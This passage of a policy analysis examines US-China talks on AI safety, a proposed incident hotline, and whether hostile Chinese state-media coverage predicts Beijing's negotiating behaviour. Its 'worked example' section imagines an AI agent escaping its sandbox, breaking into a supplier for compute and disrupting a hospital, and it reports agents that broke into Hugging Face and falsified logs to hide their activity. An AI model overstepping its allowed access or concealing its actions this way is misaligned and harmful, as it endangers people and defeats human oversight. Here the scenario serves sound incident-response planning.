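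The remark about testing goes well beyond the September texts, in which the governments promised only to exchange views. It is also closer to the technical exchange that Brookings recommended. But Bessent was telling an American audience what he expected, in prepared remarks, and in China's account of the meeting that followed, Xi did not mention testing. Bessent also did not say which tests he meant, and some are much riskier to share than others.

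He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. Six days later the Commerce Department announced its rule on renting advanced chips abroad.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's readout, reprinted as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes one sentence on AI from each leader. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua thus used the American term only when reporting Trump's remarks and the Chinese term when reporting Xi's, as the Foreign Ministry's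 answer in September had implied.

Xinhua's English readout has Xi warning of AI's "security risks", while Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, has "safety risks" in the same sentence. Both are fair translations of *anquan*, but an American negotiator's idea of what worried Xi could depend on which version they read.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese readout does not mention the agreement, and VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

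Bessent described the agreement in more than one way during the interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said it covered "any" military decision, then that AI was not to be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. A ship's defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time, would break the broadest of these rules but comply with the narrowest.

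"Involved" also sets a low standard, since it covers an officer who approves every target a machine recommends without time to examine any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone defines in advance which decisions humans must make. He agrees with the principle Bessent described, but thinks nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war.

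Bessent's account and Xinhua's could both be honest. Xi may have made his general remark about human control, and Bessent may have applied it to weapons. Or the presidents may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, perhaps because its military had not approved the wording. Bessent may also have overstated what he heard. The May summit is a reason not to dismiss him, since the agreement to hold AI talks was also slow to appear in public. But Beijing confirmed that agreement within days, and it had an obvious motive to publicise this one if it existed, because human control of AI is Xi's own phrase. Confirmation from China's defence or foreign ministry would make Bessent's claim much stronger. For now, one American official's description of a conversation is weaker evidence than the nuclear commitment of 2024.

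The two accounts also differ on competition. Bessent talked about keeping America's lead over China, while Xinhua's readout contains nothing about chips or who is ahead. Global Times, however, noted in its report on the meeting that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new chip rule. It also quoted He Weiwen, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, who said Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had introduced.

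In the same week, also in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". His remarks are consistent with an incident line and a rule about military decisions, but they are hard to reconcile with any limit on what American companies may build.

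### The meeting dated 27 November

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had formally confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of the AI Dialogue. The date fits China's promise of a round in November. The newspaper said officials were preparing the round under the trade consultations, and that the two teams had discussed the agenda and who should attend several times, in person and online.

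Neither government has publicly confirmed that the meeting took place, and no other report supports the date. It is equally unclear what followed by early December. The newspaper's account also has the two sides agreeing to meet in the fourth quarter, while the official texts give in or by November, and it describes the channel as one for "major" incidents. The September texts don't limit the channel in this way, though Bessent had said in his speech that it was for serious incidents. The newspaper's wording may come from officials or be a loose paraphrase.

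If the round did happen, it didn't need to produce much to be useful. Specialists told VOA beforehand that a first exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that both governments meant to keep talking. Sam Bresnick thought the realistic goal was to begin a conversation about those risks and what each country could do within its own system. Melanie Sisson, who studies security at the Brookings Institution, did not expect major breakthroughs either, but said a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

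Trade talks have moved faster than the AI talks. At their May summit, Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI and created a Board of Trade. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards, according to Ng. The two people leading the AI Dialogue are busy with tariffs, and neither government has announced a working group for it.

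### What an incident channel needs

The line is easier to install than to use, because officials can pass on a warning only if someone has told them about the incident. As Paul Triolo has pointed out, companies in both countries must be required to report incidents to their own governments. China's amended Cybersecurity Law does not require this.

The governments then need a threshold for calling each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident. Triolo's trigger would produce warnings while there is still time to prevent damage, but it would also produce many more of them, and senior officials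 will soon stop listening if they get calls every week about trivial intrusions. Chan's threshold would lead to fewer calls, but the first might come after patients had already been harmed.

Triolo suggests having incident reports answered by dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. China's AI safety association has no regulatory powers, so it may be unable to order a network disconnected in the middle of the night. Sisson says the leaders of both countries should be told quickly if AI affected the command of nuclear weapons or something similarly critical.

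Triolo also thinks that how long the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A useful warning may reveal a software flaw or how a company tests its models. If such details leaked or later appeared in a sanctions case, the government that shared them would send vaguer warnings the next time. Finally, the two sides need to agree on how to respond to a warning. Otherwise, the official who receives one knows that something is wrong but not what the caller will do next or what the caller expects of him.

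### A worked example: the hospital

Australia has already had a mild version of Chan's example. Its government said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes its sandbox, breaks into a Chinese software supplier in search of more computing power, and from there reaches the network of a large hospital in Chengdu. It overwrites files it does not recognise. Doctors can no longer open patient records, and the emergency department starts turning ambulances away. Nobody at the company intended this or, at first, knows about it.

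The table follows the incident from the laboratory to the hospital. Its last column compares each step with what the two governments have published.

| Step | What has to happen | What the governments have settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery | The company notices that its agent has left the test | Undefined. They have set no common standard for monitoring agents |
| 2. Domestic report | The company tells an American agency | Undefined. They have named no agency, deadline or type of event |
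| 3. Decision to notify | An American official judges the incident serious enough to tell Beijing | Undefined. Bessent spoke of serious incidents, but neither government has published a definition |
| 4. Contact | The official reaches a Chinese counterpart with authority to act | Agreed in principle. They have not said which offices will run the line |
| 5. Content | The caller identifies the affected systems and explains how to block the agent | Undefined. They have no published rule on what to disclose or withhold |
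| 6. Assessment | Chinese officials decide whether this was an accident | Undefined. They have not said what evidence either side could ask for |
| 7. Response | The company stops the agent and the hospital disconnects the infected machines | Undefined. They have not said who gives the orders or confirms the result |
| 8. Follow-up | The two sides establish the cause and discuss compensation and publicity | Undefined |

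The process could easily fail at the first step. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a company that checked its own records might find nothing unusual. The hospital would then know before the laboratory did. Chinese investigators might trace the traffic to American servers and use the line to ask whether an American agent was responsible, and the American on duty could truthfully answer that he had no idea. To be of much use in that situation, the channel would have to do more than pass on warnings. It would also have to let one government ask the other a question and oblige the other to find out the answer.

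The choice of threshold matters at step 3. Under Triolo's trigger, the American official should call as soon as the company learns that the agent has broken into the software supplier, even if the hospital is still working normally. Under Chan's, he could wait until he knew of serious harm, but he might never hear of it from the American company because it can see only its own side of the connection.

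At step 5, the caller has to decide whether to describe the flaw that the agent used. If he does, the hospital and every other hospital with the same software can fix it. But American intelligence officials may want to keep the flaw secret because they use it, or because American companies have not yet fixed it. The caller could instead give the Chinese side only the internet addresses to block. That keeps the flaw secret and might be enough to save the hospital, provided the agent doesn't move to another address.

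The sixth step is the most dangerous. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI, but the two look the same to the hospital's staff. Washington may say it was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. The company's logs could help settle the matter, if they survived and the company let a foreign government read them. Without such evidence, a Chinese official has to decide how far to trust the caller while patients are waiting, and his superiors may ask why he believed the Americans.

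Stopping the agent may also require action in both countries. The company can shut down its own servers, but the agent may have left programs running on the Chinese supplier's machines, and only Chinese officials can order those shut down. Each government would need to tell the other when it had finished. The two could agree in advance not to retaliate for a fixed number of hours while they establish the facts, though neither has publicly proposed this.

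Some of the gaps would take little effort to close. Within weeks, the governments could exchange the names of two offices and a standard form for a first message. A rehearsal with an invented hospital would reveal faults before a real hospital depended on the line. The governments would also have to decide how the channel relates to the planned military memorandum. The Chinese military runs its own hospitals, and if the agent had reached one of those, the call might have belonged on either line. Domestic reporting duties will take longer, because each government must impose them on its own companies.

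### How far the talks have got

Of the four levels of cooperation set out at the start, the two governments have reached dialogue, although the only official session on AI since Geneva that both acknowledge was part of a day of trade talks. They have promised to warn each other of incidents but have not said how. Bessent has said he expects them to share testing methods, but Beijing has not publicly endorsed the idea.

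The two governments have not agreed on any limit on AI that either could verify in the other's laboratories. The nuclear commitment of 2024 restricts how their militaries may use AI, and the Shenzhen conversation, as Bessent described it, would lead to further restrictions. Neither measure would slow the development of any model, and each government would have to rely entirely on the other's word. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the tariff truce will probably take up much of their time.

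## Whether hostile coverage predicts how Beijing behaves in talks

Chinese outlets published hostile coverage of the United States before Beijing broke off talks in 2022 and 2024, but also before many meetings that went ahead. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* covers more than 800,000 Weibo posts by state-affiliated outlets and finds that derogatory news about foreign rivals was consistently common. Predicting a walkout whenever coverage turned hostile would therefore produce many false alarms.

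Days before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, Chinese officials condemned American actions in Latin America and the Middle East as dangerous and irresponsible. In *China's Rage Machine*, Miles Yu interpreted the anger as a sign that Beijing had few options. The visit went ahead and restarted the AI talks, so a forecast of failure based on the hostile language would have been wrong. A better forecast needs to distinguish between kinds of hostile language, which political scientists have tried to do, mostly in territorial disputes.

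### Threats, bluster and provocation

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they may still meet with disapproval at home for looking weak. To test this, Weiss and Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes (*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, 2019). In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and compare their answers. One of their experiments used an invented crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events.

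Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't carry out. Li and Chen (2018) found similar disapproval of empty threats and broken commitments in survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. Their respondents worried about damage to China's international reputation.

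By this standard the September editorials were bluster at most, because they accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI but did not promise any Chinese response. Chinese officials could therefore meet the Americans in New York a week later without breaking a public promise. The editorials may even have helped them a little at home, though respondents in these experiments were judging a government's statements and might care less about a newspaper's.

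Accusations can also create pressure even when they contain no threat. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined two survey experiments with a quasi-experiment based on real American naval patrols in the South China Sea, which the researchers did not control. They found that when people saw a foreign act as a provocation, they put more pressure on Beijing to respond and disapproved if it did not. If newspapers persuade readers that Amodei's proposals are a provocation, an official who then signs an agreement with the Americans may look weak.

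That is the best experimental support for the view that coverage does harm, but an essay by a company executive is a much weaker provocation than a warship. The November rule on renting chips abroad is closer to the cases in the research, because a government imposed it and it hurt Chinese companies directly. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, which may have satisfied some of the demand for a response, and Xi still met Trump two days later.

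Leaders also have ways to make restraint more popular. Weiss and Dafoe's respondents approved of restraint more when the government justified it by pointing to future success. In a 2015 survey experiment, Quek and Johnston examined several other arguments for backing down, such as the harm conflict would do to China's development. Beijing could easily adapt that argument to AI by presenting a safety agreement as protection for an industry it wants to grow.

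Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong and John Koo (2024) studied a dispute closer to AI, the trade war with the United States, and found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of de-escalation by presenting it as a win. But Beijing's claim can be undermined if Washington also claims a win. This may help explain why Chinese officials would neither confirm nor deny that Xi liked the name "super intelligence". An open endorsement would have made the September agreement look more like Trump's win.

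Changing the official line can hurt the government's standing, however. *Doublespeak* examines China's sudden abandonment of its Covid-19 restrictions after years of propaganda defending them. In its survey experiment, inconsistent messages lowered people's opinion of how the government had handled the disease. If Chinese outlets spend years describing any slowdown in AI as an American plot, Beijing will find it harder to explain why it has agreed to slow down. So far the outlets have objected mainly to Amodei's terms, which leaves Beijing some room to agree to a slowdown.

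### Campaigns that calm the public

Some media campaigns signal that the government is about to act moderately. In *The Dog that Barks*, Frances Yaping Wang (2018) compared nineteen Chinese diplomatic crises over territory, examined four of them in detail and analysed the content of People's Daily. She explains the campaigns by the gap between what the public wants and what the government plans to do. According to Columbia University's summary of her later book, *The Art of State Persuasion*, the state runs a mobilisation campaign when the public is more moderate than its policy, and a pacification campaign when the public is more hawkish than the policy.

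Wang's main example of pacification is the 2016 South China Sea arbitration, which the Philippines won. Chinese outlets denounced the tribunal at length. Wang argues that the campaign calmed a militant public and prepared the way for a moderate policy, according to *The Dog that Barks* (2018), a University of Notre Dame notice for a lecture she gave. An outlet that sounds as angry as its readers can keep their trust while steering them away from demanding a fight. Three months after the ruling, the Philippine president was in Beijing for talks.

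If September's coverage worked this way, it was good news for the talks. China Daily's editorial roughly fit the pattern, since it attacked the Americans and then argued for dealing with them, but an editorial in English does little to calm people who read the news in Chinese. A pacification campaign also requires an angry domestic public, and nobody has published a survey of what ordinary Chinese people think of Anthropic. The reaction to Liu Shengyu's post suggests that technologists were angry. But in five earlier surveys on security policy, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish and that internet users and elites were more hawkish still, so online comments probably overstate the wider public's anger.

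Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, warn that scholars often treat complementary explanations of Chinese propaganda as competing ones. The same article can give readers at home an outlet for anger, serve as a warning to a foreign government and attract traffic to a newspaper, so it is hard to infer a single purpose from the text.

### Graded warnings

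Beijing has a separate vocabulary for warnings it wants foreigners to take seriously. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the U.S. National Defense University, describes a sequence of signals China has used to deter an adversary before resorting to force. As a crisis continues, the warnings come from higher-level official sources and the threat of force becomes more explicit. The study's detailed cases run from 1961 to 2004.

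In September 2026 nothing on that ladder concerned the AI talks. The Foreign Ministry complained about fearmongering, and the Commerce Ministry rejected the distillation charge, but neither said that China might skip the talks. An analyst who ignored the tabloid and watched only for a conditional threat from a ministry would have expected the talks to go ahead. The November threat of countermeasures came from a ministry and was conditional, but the condition concerned chip rules.

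China does not always act on even authoritative warnings in economic disputes. On 29 May 2019, People's Daily published a commentary on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, that told Washington, "Don't say we didn't warn you." The paper had used the same phrase before the border war with India in 1962 and the invasion of Vietnam in 1979. A month after the commentary, Xi and Trump agreed in Osaka to restart trade talks, and China did not cut off rare earth exports that year.

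How important state media say an issue is may be a better guide to Beijing's behavior than how rude their articles are. Across 22 foreign crises and disputes between 1949 and 2020, Beijing was more likely to escalate soon after People's Daily had described the stakes as high. On AI, an article that put American chip controls among China's "core interests", a term Beijing uses for Taiwan, would be much more significant than an insult to Amodei.

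Street protests are a stronger signal than editorials because they are dangerous for the government too. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that the decision to tolerate them is informative because the police may struggle to end them. Officials let crowds besiege the American embassy in 1999, after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, but kept students off the streets in 2001, after the collision near Hainan. The campaign against Anthropic seems to have stayed in print and online, where propaganda officials could have ended it by telling outlets to stop.

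Some American analysts refuse to infer intentions from any Chinese statement. *What Does China Want?*, published in the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, quotes a former Pentagon official who calls such statements propaganda. The article argues in response that claims Beijing repeats to schoolchildren and in Party training at least show what it wants its own people to believe. By that test, Xi's statement that AI should stay under human control is better evidence than an English-language editorial, because Chinese regulators repeat it to Chinese companies.

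### From territory to AI

These findings come mostly from disputes over islands and borders, and may not transfer well to AI. Chinese people learn at school that Taiwan and the South China Sea belong to China, but few use Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, and many may have no opinion of Anthropic's chief executive. An official who compromises over AI testing therefore risks less public anger than one who appears to give up an island.

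The public also can't punish anyone for a concession it doesn't know about. An agreement to share test methods is easier to hide than a concession over a reef, because Beijing can leave it out of the official readout. If the two presidents did reach the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, Beijing did not publish it.

The experiments measured approval of the government, not whether officials attend talks or what they agree to. Several of the surveys are also about a decade old, and respondents in an authoritarian state may hide what they think. The research is most useful for showing that harsh words don't commit Beijing to harsh conduct unless they contain a promise that someone would notice it breaking.

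### August 2022 and July 2024

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the U.S. House, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later China's Foreign Ministry, citing her visit, cancelled three kinds of military meeting and suspended five kinds of cooperation, including climate talks and work against drug trafficking.

On 28 July, before Pelosi's visit, Xi told Biden by telephone that those who play with fire perish by it, and state media published the remark the same day. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the Chinese military would not sit idly by. Hu Xijin, the retired editor of Global Times, went further, writing that China could shoot down Pelosi's plane if American fighters escorted it and ignored warning shots. China did respond to the visit, as Xi and the ministry had warned, but not in the way Hu had suggested.

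None of this gave the Americans reason to expect that climate talks would suffer. A better clue had come eleven months earlier, in September 2021, when China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told John Kerry, the American climate envoy, that cooperation on climate could not remain an oasis while the rest of the relationship was a desert. The remark was polite, so a search for hostile articles would have missed it. It is also the most relevant one for AI, because climate change, like loss of control, is a danger to both countries that diplomats had hoped to keep separate from their other disputes.

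American and Chinese officials held arms control talks on nuclear weapons and non-proliferation in November 2023. Sun Xiaobo, who now speaks for the Foreign Ministry on AI, led China's delegation. On 17 July 2024 a ministry spokesman announced that China was putting off discussion of another round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

In June Washington had approved a sale of drones and missiles worth about $360 million, and Chinese outlets had carried the ministries' protests. They had printed similar protests after sales the previous winter, when Beijing did not suspend the talks, so the coverage was a poor guide to when it would. American officials had also complained that China was not responding to their proposals, so Beijing had little to lose by stopping the talks.

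In both cases Beijing's stated reason was an action over Taiwan by the American government or one of its most senior politicians. Neither involved a company. Xi and Biden still made their commitment on nuclear weapons and AI in Peru four months after Beijing suspended the arms control talks. The climate talks resumed after the two presidents met in Bali in November 2022, but regular military contacts took about a year longer to restore.

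The two walkouts are a biased sample because they exclude cases where similar language preceded a meeting. In April 2025, as American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent, China's Commerce Ministry promised to "fight to the end". Within about a month, the two governments were negotiating in Geneva. On 1 May, shortly before Beijing said publicly that it was considering talks, the account Yuyuan Tantian reported that Washington was asking for them. That report is a reason to pay attention to the negotiating terms the account published in August 2026, despite its sarcasm about Anthropic.

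### AIDS propaganda and the INF Treaty

In October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published the claim that American military scientists had created the AIDS virus. The following year Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a cartoon of a scientist selling a test tube of the virus to an American general. The KGB had helped plant the story abroad, and newspapers in many countries repeated it.

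During those same years, American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It eliminated a class of missiles and let each country station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. An accusation far worse than anything Global Times wrote about Anthropic did not prevent a demanding and verified agreement. The Soviet Union had walked out of the earlier missile talks in November 1983, but that was when American missiles arrived in Western Europe.

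The propaganda did damage lower-level cooperation, though. American health officials told Moscow that they would not work with Soviet scientists on AIDS while the campaign continued, and Secretary of State George Shultz complained to Gorbachev in person in October 1987. Soviet scientists then publicly disowned the story, and it faded from the Soviet press. The campaign thus hurt joint research on AIDS, the subject of the false story, while arms control went ahead. If AI follows that pattern, contact between Anthropic and Chinese laboratories is more at risk than contact between Bessent and He Lifeng.

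The comparison has serious limits. Inspectors could count missiles and watch a factory gate, whereas nobody can yet check a training run so easily. The two superpowers had comparable arsenals and nearly two decades of practice in arms control, and Gorbachev badly wanted to cut military spending. No Soviet or American company could have kept building the missiles on its own. The treaty is also a success picked out in hindsight, and one case can't show how often negotiators succeed in such conditions.

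### Three hypotheses for autumn 2026

Hostile coverage could block talks, have nothing to do with them, or serve as bargaining pressure. Each possibility leads to different expectations for the weeks between September and the end of November.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage blocks talks | Beijing delays or downgrades meetings after the harshest articles, or refuses specific forms of cooperation | The New York talks took place a week after the editorials, and Beijing agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel, though with few details |
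| Coverage is separate from talks | Meetings keep to their timetable, and negotiators respond to government actions | Officials kept to the plan for mid-September, and ministries reacted quickly to the distillation advisory and the chip rule |
| Coverage is bargaining pressure | Hostile articles increase before a meeting, make a demand that negotiators repeat, and ease off if the Americans concede | Yuyuan Tantian published terms three weeks before the talks, but the published outcomes do not include them |

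The strong version of the blocking hypothesis, that hostile coverage can stop a meeting, fits the evidence poorly. Articles of that kind ran in the week before 20 September, and the meeting still took place. A weaker version, that coverage makes officials agree to less, remains possible. The September texts do contain few commitments, but the Geneva meeting of 2024 achieved even less, before Chinese outlets had become hostile to Anthropic.

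The separation hypothesis fits the order of events best. The Foreign Ministry's briefings shared a little language with the editorials, but neither government's list of outcomes mentioned Anthropic or any other company. The November chip rule did not change the timetable either. However, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because almost any meeting held on schedule fits it.

The case that the hostile coverage was meant as bargaining pressure rests on the Yuyuan Tantian article and China Daily's demand for a seat at the table. The timing weakens that case, because the main burst of hostility came when Chinese editors replied within two days to Amodei's essay, and he chose when to publish it. An editor who wanted to influence the talks could still have used the essay for that purpose.

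The editorials also expressed wishes but lacked the threats that pressure normally needs. In Thomas Schelling's account of coercion, which NDU Press (2021) applies to China's border crisis with India, one country uses threats to make another comply with its wishes. Yuyuan Tantian came closer to a threat with its condition about American audits, but Chinese negotiators attended anyway.

Angry publicity may be a poor way to win concessions. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* draws on a 2022 survey experiment in eleven countries about how foreigners react to Chinese public anger. It describes the role of Chinese public opinion in the country's foreign policy as "apparently counterproductive". Chinese officials could still try it, since governments often use methods that don't work.

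### Why September cannot settle the matter

Reuters had reported plans for the talks in July, two months before Amodei's essay, so the meeting in New York shows mainly that the editorials did not make Beijing cancel an existing commitment. Beijing also had strong reasons not to cancel, since Xi was due in Washington that week and there was a tariff truce to preserve. Having to propose a new meeting in late September would have been a harder test of Beijing's willingness to talk.

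The meeting should change an observer's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the three hypotheses an equal chance of about 33 percent. Because the meeting was already arranged, the observer thinks it had a 60 percent chance of going ahead if coverage blocks talks, 90 percent if coverage is separate and 80 percent if it is bargaining pressure. After the meeting takes place, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the hypotheses about 26, 39 and 35 percent. The blocking hypothesis is now less likely, but it is far from refuted. Its probability would have fallen to about 6 percent if it had implied only a 10 percent chance of the meeting, but few people would defend a version that strong.

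Nobody can observe what the talks would have achieved if Chinese editors had ignored the essay. The delegates might have named the two offices for the incident channel, or they might have written the same sentences. Chinese officials' recollections might help one day, although the officials could not be certain what their colleagues would have accepted in a friendlier atmosphere.

The hostile coverage and the modest results of talks may also share a cause. Chinese leaders who distrusted Washington because of chip controls would probably tolerate harsh editorials and offer little in talks. Hostile coverage and modest results would then occur together even if the editorials had no influence on negotiators.

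### Observations that would help

Researchers could learn more by counting hostile articles in the 30 days before and after each round of the AI Dialogue. They would also record new American restrictions and everything Anthropic published. They might begin to see a pattern after eight or ten rounds, but that many could take years.

A postponed round of talks or a cancelled visit between laboratories would be evidence that hostile coverage blocks cooperation if it followed a surge in coverage and no new American measure or dispute over Taiwan could explain it. The evidence would be stronger if cooperation involving American companies stopped while meetings between officials continued, as happened with AIDS research. It would be stronger still if Chinese delegates refused to discuss a test because Anthropic had designed it but agreed to discuss an equivalent test from a British institute.

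The view that coverage and talks are separate would gain support if rounds of talks continued through several bursts of hostile coverage and stopped only when Washington acted. Two dates in early 2027 could test this. The tariff truce expires on 10 January, and the chip rule's grace period ends in mid-February. If Beijing suspended the dialogue then, while its newspapers were publishing nothing new about Amodei, the chip rule or the trade dispute would be a much better explanation than the coverage.

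Hostile coverage would suggest bargaining pressure if it increased shortly before scheduled rounds of talks, even when Anthropic had published nothing. Chinese officials would also need to repeat the articles' demands in the talks, and the articles would need to become milder after an American concession. A leaked propaganda instruction linking the coverage to a negotiating date would be more convincing than any count of articles.
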